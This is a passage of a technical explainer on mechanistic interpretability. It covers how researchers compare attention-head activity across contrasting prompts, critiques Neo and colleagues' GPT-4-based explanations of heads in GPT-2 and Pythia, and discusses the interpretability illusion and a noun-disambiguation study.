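# Finding attention heads that specialise in particular linguistic contexts by comparing their activity across prompts

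## What an attention head does and how its activity is compared

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a long list of numbers), and revises those vectors over a series of layers until the last layer yields a prediction, usually of the next token. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 144 heads, and Meta's Llama 2 7B has 1,024. Training adjusts all the heads together without anyone assigning them functions, so researchers have to run experiments afterwards to find out what a particular head does.

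Researchers look for specialised heads, which contribute mainly in one kind of context. They often do this by running the model on two sets of prompts that differ, as far as possible, in only one linguistic property. The two sets form a contrast, and a measured difference in a head's activity between them is a differential response. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network that produce its outputs. The results depend heavily on what "activity" means, and the word has at least four meanings in this literature.

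### Inside one head

Every token has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a plain representation of the token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the channel and adds its result to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore writes the vector at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Attention heads are the only components that bring in information from other tokens, since the multi-layer perceptrons transform each token's vector separately.

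To update token $t$, a head multiplies that token's vector $x_t$ by a trained matrix to get a query, $q_t = W_Q x_t$. It multiplies the vector of every token $j$ it can draw on by two further matrices, to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each token $j$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

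$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the softmax gives the first a weight of 0.79 and each of the others just under 0.11. If the first score rises to 3, the other two weights drop to about 0.05, even though their scores are still 0. The weights for all tokens make up the attention pattern, and a head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight.

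The head then adds up the values in proportion to the weights and passes the sum through one last matrix:

$$h_t = W_O \sum_j A_{t,j}\, v_j$$

The result, $h_t$, is the head output, which the head adds to the residual stream at token $t$. In GPT-style models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, while in BERT, a Google model used in much of the early research, it can also attend to later ones. Some newer models, such as Llama 3, share keys and values within groups of heads, but each head still has its own queries and attention pattern.

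Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula contains two separable operations. The query and key matrices determine which tokens a head draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and writes. An attention pattern therefore shows where information came from but not what it was.

### Early readings of the attention pattern

The pattern is nonetheless easy to extract and draw, and much of the early evidence that heads specialise in grammar came from inspecting it. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) treated each of the 144 heads in BERT's base model as a crude parser. For each word, the head's prediction was the other word that received the most attention, and the researchers checked these predictions against annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with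 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed rule, which always picks the word a set distance away. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7% for a fixed rule. Some high scores were less impressive than they looked because a fixed rule also did well. For example, one head matched particles to verbs, as in "give up", with 99.1% accuracy, but a fixed rule reached 91.4%. No head did well across all grammatical relations together, where the best reached 34.5%, against 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

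In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied models that translate from English into Russian, German and French, with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. They classed a head as positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position, in practice a neighbouring word, at least 90% of the time. They classed it as syntactic if it identified some grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than the best positional rule. One head in the first layer fitted neither description and pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

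Voita and colleagues also put the patterns to a harder test by removing heads. They trained the English–Russian model further with a penalty on every active head, until 38 of the 48 encoder heads had switched off. BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations out of 100, fell by 0.15 points, and the heads with clear positional and syntactic functions were the last to switch off. The test is confounded because the encoder kept learning as heads were removed, and some functions moved to the remaining heads. Still, it connects the appearance of a head's attention pattern with the head's importance for translation.

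By then, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they mostly do not. In the text classifiers they tested, attention agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered, and they could often find very different weights that gave the same prediction. For one negative film review, the trained model attended to "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", the output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative.

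Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the altered weights, because they had changed the weights one text at a time, separately from the parameters that normally compute them. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction even if others exist. They then tested the learned weights by giving them to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. When detecting diabetes in hospital records, this network scored 0.753 (out of 1) with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights trained to be misleading. On anaemia records, however, the misleading weights did just as well as the learned ones, and on news articles the original classifier barely needed attention.

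These experiments used recurrent networks with one attention layer, so neither side had tested a transformer's heads. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two small Llama models. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head at once, and confirmed in two of the models that attention to those tokens rose by 16 to 24%. Prediction did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama and seemed to get worse in the larger one. In OPT it both improved and worsened, with a net effect near zero. The study is small, with two random seeds for each Llama model, and changing all heads at once reveals little about any single head. Still, the results are consistent with the more cautious reading of the 2019 dispute, that the attention pattern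 accurately records the weights a head used but doesn't show how much the output depended on them.

### Four measures of a head's activity

The measure that needs the least computation is the attention weight itself, $A_{t,j}$, for a chosen pair of tokens. It always lies between 0 and 1, which makes heads easy to compare, but it does not account for the vector that the weight multiplies.

The length of the head output, $\lVert h_t \rVert$, takes that vector into account. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a version for single words, which multiplies the attention weight by the length of the word's value vector after the output matrix has transformed it, $A_{t,j}\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$.

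The two measures can give very different results. For example, if attention to a certain word rises from 0.1 on one prompt to 0.7 on another in each of two heads, a comparison of attention weights ranks the heads as equal. In the first head, the word's transformed value vector has length 2, so its contribution rises from 0.2 to 1.4, a gain of 1.2. In the second, the vector has length 0.1, so the contribution rises from 0.01 to 0.07, a gain of only 0.06, one-twentieth as large. This assumes that each vector has the same length on both prompts, which may not be true of real vectors. A head's total output also depends on the other words, whose combined weight falls from 0.9 to 0.3. If their vectors resemble this word's vector, the total output will be almost the same on both prompts despite the large change in attention.

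Real heads are usually less extreme. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors within a head were typically 0.78 to 1.22 times the average length, although in one head of layer 2 the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The biggest mismatches between attention and contribution consistently involved a separator marker with no meaning of its own. Clark and colleagues had found that this marker received more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10, and had guessed that heads attend to it by default when their function does not apply to the current word. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more attention the marker received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words), so it contributed little. Researchers now call such a token an attention sink. In GPT-style models, it is usually the first token.

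Two head outputs of equal length can push a prediction in opposite directions, so a third measure takes direction into account. It is the projection of the head output onto a chosen direction, $h_t \cdot u$, where $u$ has length one. The vector $u$ usually comes from the model's final step, which compares the finished residual stream with a trained vector for each word in the vocabulary to give that word a score, called its logit. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out the arithmetic in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Because the finished vector is a sum, the score is also a sum, and each head contributes a direct share to it. The sign of the difference between a head's shares in two words' scores shows which score the head directly raises relative to the other.

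Suppose, in the example, that $u$ is the direction that favours "is" over "are". If the word's vector in the stronger head is at right angles to $u$, its gain of 1.2 has no direct effect on the choice of verb. At an angle of 60 degrees, it adds 0.6 along $u$. The weaker head can add at most 0.06. But the projection measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so it misses a head in layer 3 whose output matters because a head in layer 9 uses it.

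The last measure is the change in the model's loss when a researcher ablates the head, or removes its contribution. It equals the loss without the head minus the loss with it. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so worse predictions mean higher loss. This measures the head's effect, not its activation, though people often discuss the two together. It includes both the head's direct effect on the model's output and its indirect effect through later layers.

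The weak point of ablation is the choice of replacement for the head's output. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on some other prompt. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the model into states that do not arise in normal running. When that happens, part of the damage comes from the replacement itself. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because later components sometimes make up for a missing head, an effect known as self-repair. A small rise in loss therefore does not prove that the head was doing nothing.

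Induction heads are probably the best-known type of head, and even their definition depends on the choice of measure. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Tamsin Okoro", then at the next "Tamsin" the head attends to "Okoro" and makes "Okoro" more likely to be predicted next. Elhage and colleagues, who named these heads, found them only in models with at least two layers of attention, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why. The first "Okoro" and the second "Tamsin" initially share no information, so a head in an earlier layer must copy information about the preceding token, "Tamsin", into the vector for "Okoro" before the query from the second "Tamsin" can match the key at "Okoro".

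*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, defines an induction head by its effect, as any head that makes B more likely after the sequence A, B, …, A when the tokens are completely random. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead score heads by their attention. They feed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and average the attention weight that each token in the repeat puts on the token that followed its first occurrence. Both tests use random tokens because random text has no grammar or meaning, so repetition is the only regularity a head can respond to.

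### From a contrast to a test

With natural language such purity is out of reach, and the procedure has to make up for it. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Build the contrast. The tightest form is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one word or one grammatical feature. Looser sets of prompts should at least match in length, word frequency and the distance between the words of interest. In GPT-2, Dangal and Shakya found, average attention to a token 20 places back is only a quarter of that to a token five places back. Kobayashi and colleagues found that commoner words have shorter transformed vectors in BERT. A mismatch in either respect can produce a difference that has nothing to do with the property under study.
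2. Choose the measure and the token position, preferably before looking at any results. A head has an output at every token, and an average over the whole prompt can bury a strong response at one of them.
3. Compute the difference for each head: its mean on one side of the contrast minus its mean on the other, set against the variation from prompt to prompt.
4. Repeat the measurement, for the heads that stand out, on new prompts with different vocabulary and sentence frames.
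5. Ablate those heads on both sides of the contrast, and ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison.

Yin and Steinhardt's study illustrates the later steps well and shows how they can overturn a plausible explanation. They studied in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Many researchers credited this ability to induction heads. The other candidates were function vector heads, whose average output on a task helps to restore the right answer when a researcher inserts it into a prompt with scrambled examples. Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to find these heads and 19 other tasks to test them. They then mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, choosing the top scorers of one type or the other, and compared the results with those from ablating random heads.

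At first, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. But heads' induction and function vector scores were correlated. The two top groups hardly overlapped, yet the top heads in each typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablation of induction heads but left the top 2% of function vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy then fell only about as much as it did with random ablation. Most of the apparent effect of induction heads had come from a few heads that scored highly on both measures.

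The outcome also depended on the measure of in-context learning. Earlier work had measured it as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models got larger.

### Three claims of rising strength

Results of this kind can support three different claims, which papers do not always distinguish. For example, a head's output vector at the token after a sentence might be three times as long when the sentence is a question as when it is a statement. If the difference recurs on new prompts, the head shows a differential response. This claim covers only one measure, at one position, on one sort of prompt.

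Suppose next that ablating the head raises the loss by 0.30 after questions and by 0.02 after statements. This effect is selective, meaning that the model relies on the head more in one context than in the others tested. The head might be just as important in untested contexts, such as recipes or verse.

Calling the head specialised in questions is an even stronger claim. It means that the head's contribution is concentrated in questions, and that this is because they are questions. The head might only detect question marks, which a researcher can check using questions that lack the mark ("who rang", in a text message) and statements that have one ("You rang him?"). If the head responds to the punctuation, the original description was wrong, even though the measurements were correct. The head may also do several unrelated things in other contexts, which would make it polysemantic.

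Removing a head that responds differently across contexts may not affect performance in some contexts more than others, because another head may supply the same information. A head can also respond similarly in every context but matter more in some. For example, induction heads rely on an early-layer head that copies information about each token into the next position, whatever the text. Its attention pattern would look much the same in every context, but removing it should do the most harm where the text repeats itself.

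Theorists have begun to explain why training produces specialised heads, using simplified models. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a model in which all heads first learn the same average signal, then diverge one after another towards finer features, while some remain redundant. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) instead varies the amount of training data. In a small BERT model, heads that track syntax appeared sharply once the dataset was large enough. In the accompanying mathematical model, heads trained on too little data could differ from one another merely by fitting chance patterns in the sample.

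## Heads that predict the same word in different phrases

Many English phrases end in "as", including "as early as", "such as" and "so long as". A language model might use the same attention heads to predict the last word in all of them, or it might use one head for comparisons and another for lists of examples. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, looked for heads that help to predict a word in some phrases but not in others. They studied three sizes of GPT-2 (124, 355 and 774 million parameters) and two of Pythia, a family of open research models (160 million and 1.4 billion). These are small, old models, and the study was an early attempt to use another language model, GPT-4, to identify what individual heads respond to.

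For each head, Neo and colleagues split a single set of prompts into two groups according to the head's activity, then asked GPT-4 how the groups differed. The usual comparison starts with two matched sets of prompts. Splitting by activity can reveal distinctions that no one thought to look for, but because the groups aren't matched, they may differ in several ways at once.

### From a neuron to the heads that drive it

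A head output in GPT-2 Large is a vector of 1,280 numbers, which is hard to interpret directly. Neo and colleagues therefore measured it against something with a clearer function, a single neuron in one of the later multi-layer perceptrons. The neuron computes its activation by taking the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights and applying a fixed function that maps negative values to around zero. It then multiplies its output weights by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

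The output weights show what the neuron does to the prediction. If they point in the same direction as the vector for "as", a strong activation makes "as" more likely to come next. Neo and colleagues gave each neuron $i$ a congruence score, its largest dot product with the vector of any token in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$s_i = \max_{t \in \mathcal{V}} \; w^{i}_{\text{out}} \cdot e^{t}$$

Here $w^{i}_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output weights and $e^{t}$ is the vector of token $t$. They called a neuron with a high score a next-token neuron. In GPT-2 Large they kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers, 200 in all, because such neurons cluster near the end of the model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* offers separate evidence that GPT-2 has neurons of roughly this kind. It compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points and found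 that 1 to 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs. One function it identified was making the next token more or less likely to fall within a particular set, so some of these neurons may promote a family of words rather than a single word.

Neo and colleagues next looked for text that strongly activates each neuron. They ran the model on 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a public collection of code, books, academic writing and other text, and kept the 20 on which the neuron reached its highest activation. They then cut words from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of that activation, and discarded any prompt still longer than 100 tokens. For a neuron that predicts "go", this reduced a news article about a new ballpark in Oakland to "while baseball stadiums can come and".

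Short prompts are easier to compare, but shortening them can remove text that a head depends on. This could happen to a head that responds to the subject of the whole article, if it contributed less than a fifth of the neuron's activation. The procedure therefore favours heads that respond to nearby words, which may be one reason so many of the published examples are set phrases.

To find which heads were driving the neuron, Neo and colleagues computed a head attribution score, the dot product of the head output with the neuron's input weights:

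$$A = h_t \cdot w_{\text{in}}$$

This score uses the same projection measure, but the direction comes from a neuron instead of a word and need not have unit length. It measures the head's direct contribution to the neuron's input, ignoring the rescaling that GPT-2 applies to the residual stream before that input is computed. Heads in later layers than the neuron score zero because their output can't affect it.

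Neo and colleagues called a head "active" on a prompt if its attribution score was more than two standard deviations above the mean score of all heads on that prompt. The cut-off depends on the other heads' scores, so a head's label can change even when its own score stays the same. For example, if one head in a 20-head model scores 3 on a prompt and the other 19 score 0, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.65. The cut-off is then about 1.46, so the head is active. If the same head scores 3 on another prompt, but a second head scores 9 and the remaining 18 score 0, the cut-off rises to about 4.67. The first head is now inactive, even though its effect on the neuron is the same.

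The last filter kept only heads that were active on 25 to 75% of a neuron's top prompts (5 to 15 prompts out of 20). This removed heads that drive the neuron almost always or only rarely. Each remaining head was active on some prompts and inactive on others, so there was always a split to explain, whether or not it had a linguistic basis.

### Explaining the division and testing the explanation

Neo and colleagues adapted the remaining steps from OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. For each head, they gave GPT-4 a list of active prompts, a list of inactive prompts and the word that the head helps to predict, and GPT-4 described what made the head active. They then collected 10 new prompts from a separate part of the Pile, all of which strongly activated the same neuron. GPT-4 predicted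 from the explanation alone whether the head would be active on each one.

This second stage is essential because a language model can write a fluent account of almost any two lists. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL activated on all the text that fitted GPT-4's explanations of them, and on no other text. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

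Some explanations of the heads' behaviour look convincing. In GPT-2, one head drives the "as" neuron in "available as early as" and "would reach as high as", but not in "other kinds of work, such as" or "whatever he wants so long as". GPT-4 described the prompts where the head was active as phrases about an approximate time, a possible range, or a comparison with a speed or level. A head linked to "only" is active in phrases that state a condition or purpose, such as "for reference purposes only". Pythia 1.4B has a head that promotes "at" in "your capital is at risk" and "lives are at stake".

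The "number" neuron in GPT-2 Large has two such heads. One activates it for rankings ("peaked at number one") and the other for identification ("passport number", "account number"). The moving cut-off could produce this pattern even if only the ranking head is specialised. If that head contributes very strongly on chart positions, the cut-off rises there, and a head that contributes equally to every "number" falls below it. The second head would then count as active only on passports and telephones. The raw attribution scores would show whether it is specialised, since a real identification head should score lower on rankings regardless of the ranking head's score.

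A few good examples could also be luck, so the scores across all heads matter more. Neo and colleagues describe their head explanation score as the average of two rates. The true positive rate is the share of active prompts that GPT-4 correctly called active, and the true negative rate is the share of inactive prompts that it correctly called inactive. The printed formula is different:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP} + \frac{TN}{TN+FN}\right)$$

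$TP$ and $TN$ count the correct "active" and "inactive" predictions, while $FP$ and $FN$ count the wrong ones. The printed formula divides by the number of prompts GPT-4 labelled active or inactive, whereas the two rates in the description divide by the number that were actually active or inactive. Suppose a head is active on eight of the ten test prompts, and GPT-4 identifies four of them, misses four, and gets both inactive prompts right. Then $TP=4$, $FN=4$, $TN=2$ and $FP=0$. The score as described is $(4/8 + 2/2)/2 = 0.75$, but the printed formula gives $(4/4 + 2/6)/2 = 0.67$.

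Another rule in the paper suggests that Neo and colleagues computed the formula rather than the rates they described. If GPT-4 puts no prompts in one of the two classes, the score is the other class's term alone instead of the average of the two. The formula needs this rule because one of its denominators would otherwise be zero. The described rates would not need it, since they are undefined only when all the test prompts really belong to one class, and Neo and colleagues removed those cases. Under this rule, if GPT-4 answers "active" every time for a head that is active on eight of ten prompts, the score is 0.8, even though GPT-4 has not distinguished active prompts from inactive ones. The described rates would give a score of 0.5.

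In GPT-2 Large the mean score was 0.571 when GPT-4 wrote its explanations from 10 prompts, 0.575 with 20 and 0.565 with 30. Random guessing would average about 0.5, so the typical explanation was only slightly informative. Some individual heads scored much higher, but with ten test prompts this could be luck, since random guessing would get at least eight right for about one head in 18.

As a baseline, Neo and colleagues repeated the procedure in GPT-2 Large with 20 randomly chosen neurons from each of the last five layers. These scores clustered towards the low end, with a longer tail of high scores (a skew of +0.23, compared with −0.13 for next-token neurons). Mean scores exceeded the random baseline in the other models too, and a test comparing the whole distributions found a statistically significant difference. The explanations therefore contain some information on average, but this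 doesn't show that any particular explanation is reliable.

A model with randomised parameters is another useful baseline, besides a random choice of neurons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, scored automatic explanations of components in trained Pythia models and in randomised copies, which had learned nothing. The components were extracted by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into many rarely active parts. In many settings, the trained and randomised models received similar scores. The paper did not test attention heads, but the same control would be easy to add here. Shuffling the active and inactive labels before giving them to GPT-4 would also show how well it does when there is nothing to explain.

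Neo and colleagues tested the heads by ablation. In every model, removing a head lowered the probability of the neuron's word more on prompts where the head had been active than on prompts where it had been inactive. The p-values were tiny, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but they don't measure its size. The drops were small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest that similar heads or self-repair may have limited the drops.

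The ablation also supports the attribution score more than the explanations. An active head is, by definition, one that pushes strongly on a neuron that promotes the word, so removing that push should make the word less likely regardless of what activated the head. The "as" head would pass this test whether it responded to comparisons or to something else.

### Has the head only noticed a repeated word?

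The published prompts for the "as" head suggest that it might promote "as" whenever the word has appeared shortly before, rather than recognising comparisons. In "could begin as early as" and "the lead would reach as high as", the word has already occurred when the model has to predict it. In "a video game console such as" and "whatever he wants so long as", it has not. Both kinds of head would therefore divide these prompts in the same way. This alternative is an inference from the printed examples, not a finding of the paper. The examples are excerpts, so the inference would be weaker if the full inactive prompts contain an earlier "as".

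Such a head would only need to attend to a recent "as" and make that word more likely again. This is simpler than induction in the strict sense, which would require a previous "early", and the phrase contains none.

At least three descriptions of the head are therefore possible. It might respond to any earlier "as", to the grammatical construction "as … as", or to the meanings that GPT-4 listed. All three occur together in the original prompts, so those prompts cannot show which description is right. The construction always repeats "as", so the useful controls are prompts that repeat "as" without the construction, or that use the construction with a different meaning. The table gives one example of each and shows where the head should be active under each description. Every prompt stops just before "as".

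| Prompt | Any earlier "as" | "as … as" construction | Time, range or level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work could begin as early | active | active | active |
| She works as a guide in cities such | active | inactive | inactive |
| The museum sells maps and postcards, as well | active | active | inactive |
| The damage was not nearly so great | inactive | inactive | active |
| She gives tours in cities such | inactive | inactive | inactive |

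The experiment would need dozens of sentences of each type, with different vocabulary and with the earlier "as" at different distances, because a head might detect a repetition three words back and miss one ten words back. The researcher should also check that the model predicts "as" at the end of every prompt. If the "as" neuron barely responds to a prompt, that prompt is not comparable with the published cases. The researcher should report raw attribution scores, so that a head whose score has not changed is not classed as inactive because other heads score higher.

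The attention pattern alone would probably not show whether the head is copying or recognising the construction, since either kind of head might attend to the first "as". A more general test of copying could help. HeadVis, a tool presented in the Transformer Circuits Thread (2026), ranks heads by an induction score much like Yin and Steinhardt's, but computed on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. A high score for the "as" head would make repetition a more likely explanation, but a low score would not rule it out, because the head could copy the "as" before "early" even if "early" had not appeared previously in the text.

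Neo and colleagues found that GPT-4 was bad at noticing repetition. Some heads were active only when a prompt contained a repeated phrase that was about to lead to the neuron's word again. One prompt for the word "there", for example, contained "How many minutes are there" twice. GPT-4 described that head's active prompts as having "a more complex context or multiple ideas and events". For other heads of this type, it said that the active prompts were longer. This was often a result of how Neo and colleagues had shortened the prompts. If the neuron's activation depends on an earlier copy of a phrase, the cutting has to stop before it removes that copy, which leaves a longer prompt.

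They suggest that GPT-4 does better with meanings and set phrases because these recur across prompts, while each repetitive prompt repeats its own phrase. The active "as" prompts all share the same construction, and each also contains a repetition. GPT-4's preference for the construction as an explanation is therefore poor evidence against repetition. A more capable model might list both explanations, but it could not choose between them from these prompts.

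The explanation score does not solve this problem either. The ten test prompts come from the same source and pass through the same selection, so phrases like "as early as" and "as high as" are likely to dominate the active prompts again. GPT-4 could then predict every label correctly from a wrong explanation of why the head is active. Repetition is a confound, and drawing more prompts from the same pool does not remove it.

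Repetition is a less likely explanation for some examples, because neither "passport number" nor "for reference purposes only" contains an earlier copy of the predicted word. Other simple explanations may still fit those heads. For example, GPT-4 explains one head that drives a "way" neuron as responding to "all the way" when the phrase describes a complete path, a journey or an exhaustive account. But the head might respond only to the words "all the". One of the correctly predicted prompts has "ALL THE" in capitals, which GPT-2 represents with different tokens, so the head is at least not tied to a single spelling. A prompt such as "they walked the whole", followed by "way", would test whether the head responds to the meaning without the words "all the".

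### Units that seem to change meaning between datasets

A pattern that no obvious confound explains may still disappear when the text changes. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for individual neurons in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. By a neuron, they meant a single entry in the vector that represents a whole sentence in BERT's last layer. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that activated a neuron most.

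Neuron 221 appeared to have a different function in each of three datasets. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as a wartime air battle or the announcement of a new stadium. Those from a collection of novels described characters pulling documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Any one of these sets would have supported a confident explanation, but the three explanations have nothing in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

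Other neurons behaved similarly to neuron 221. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. More worryingly, patterns also appeared in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions in BERT's vector space, which correspond to no unit in the model. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore not evidence that the model uses the direction.

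Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar, but they will be different sentences in another dataset. The annotators also contributed to the illusion because some saw patterns much more readily than others. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 in 25.

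Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some evidence of consistent directions. Within a single dataset, in 23 to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets, but chance alone would produce almost none. They advise researchers to test any interpretation on several datasets.

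Neo and colleagues argue that their method may avoid the illusion, for two reasons. First, next-token neurons should behave more consistently than ordinary ones, because their output weights tie them to a particular word. Second, the Pile is a mixture of many datasets. For each of 50 neuron-head pairs, the prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, and for 37 of those pairs, from three to five.

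The argument about output weights is sound for the neuron, but GPT-4's explanation is about the head, and the neuron's output weights don't determine the contexts in which a particular head drives it. The spread of sources is also less reassuring than it looks, because the count combines a pair's active and inactive prompts. Twenty prompts might come from four parts of the Pile while all eight active ones come from the same part. The head could then be responding to the style of that source rather than to the phrase.

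One Pythia 1.4B head promotes "or", and GPT-4's explanation of it covers legal disclaimers, licensing terms and error handling in computer code. One of the prompts, "unless required by applicable law or", is standard wording in a widely used software licence. Legal text and code have little in common as language, but they often occur together in software repositories. The head might be polysemantic, or it might respond to some feature of software files. Breaking down the results by source, with both active and inactive prompts from each, would help show which.

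### What the strongest prompts leave out

Neo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied each neuron only on the 20 of 10,000 prompts (0.2%) that activated it most. Using more datasets would not remove this limitation. On the other 99.8% of prompts, the head might do the same thing more weakly, or it might do something else. The method also considers one neuron at a time. A head that drives the "as" neuron in comparisons may have different effects on thousands of other neurons, in contexts where "as" is an unlikely next word.

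Choosing the top prompts can create part of the contrast. Suppose a prompt reaches a neuron's top 20 only if the heads together contribute at least 10 to its input. If one head contributes 6, the others need to contribute only 4, but if it contributes nothing, they need to contribute all 10. Among the selected prompts, the head will therefore seem to alternate with the others, even if their contributions are unrelated in ordinary text. The moving cut-off exaggerates this because strong contributions from other heads raise it on the prompts where this head is weak.

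In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show how a narrow choice of inputs affects the scoring of explanations. They imagine a neuron that activates on pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both fit every image that activates the neuron, so looking only at those images doesn't reveal that "animal" is too broad. Looking only at the images that fit a description, and scoring it by the share that activate the neuron, gives "animal" 0.5 and "pet" 1, but also gives "dog" 1, although "dog" is too narrow. Only "pet" gets a perfect score if the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the description is divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

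Their analysis covers units whose activity is a single number and excludes whole attention heads. However, an attribution score reduces a head to a single number for each neuron and prompt, so the same reasoning applies. For the "as" head, "phrases containing an earlier 'as'" may be the equivalent of "animal", which fits every active prompt but is too broad. Or it may be the correct description, in which case GPT-4's list of meanings is the equivalent of "dog".

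Later work has widened the range of inputs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers into simpler features and has GPT-4o explain each feature from the eight contexts that activate it most strongly. GPT-4o then predicts the feature's activity on four other strongly activating contexts and four random ones. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) relies less on strongly activating examples. Its method found neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to general properties of the surrounding text, including some that never activated on the calibration text.

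Random contexts are an improvement, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on a mixture of top and random examples still failed their basic checks. The pets example suggests why. If the random images show mostly cars and furniture, "animal" separates them from the top images as well as "pet" does, and only an animal that isn't a pet, such as a bear or a flamingo, would distinguish the two labels. For the "as" head, "She works as a guide in cities such" serves the same purpose as the bear. A handful of random prompts is unlikely to include a sentence like this, so the researcher has to write some deliberately.

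## Heads that link an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long used minimal pairs, such as two sentences that differ by a single word. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used them to look for attention heads that help a model work out what an ambiguous noun means. "Lamb" refers to meat in "She liked the marinated lamb" and to an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb", and only the word before it, the cue, differs. They closely examined two Pythia models, Pythia-14M (14 million parameters, 24 heads) and Pythia-410M (410 million parameters, 384 heads). Both are tiny by current standards, but researchers can download copies saved at many points during training, which the study needed.

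### Measuring disambiguation

The sentences come from the dataset in *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021). Each ambiguous word appears in four sentences, two for each meaning, such as "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". The four sentences form six pairs. Trott and Bergen asked 77 students to rate, from 0 to 4, how related the two uses of the word were in such pairs. The average was 3.46 when the meaning was the same and 1.31 when it was different.

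The dataset also contains verbs, but the word that settles their meaning comes after them, as in "broke the promise", and Pythia's heads cannot attend to later words. Rivière and Trott therefore kept only the 84 nouns, which gave them 504 pairs.

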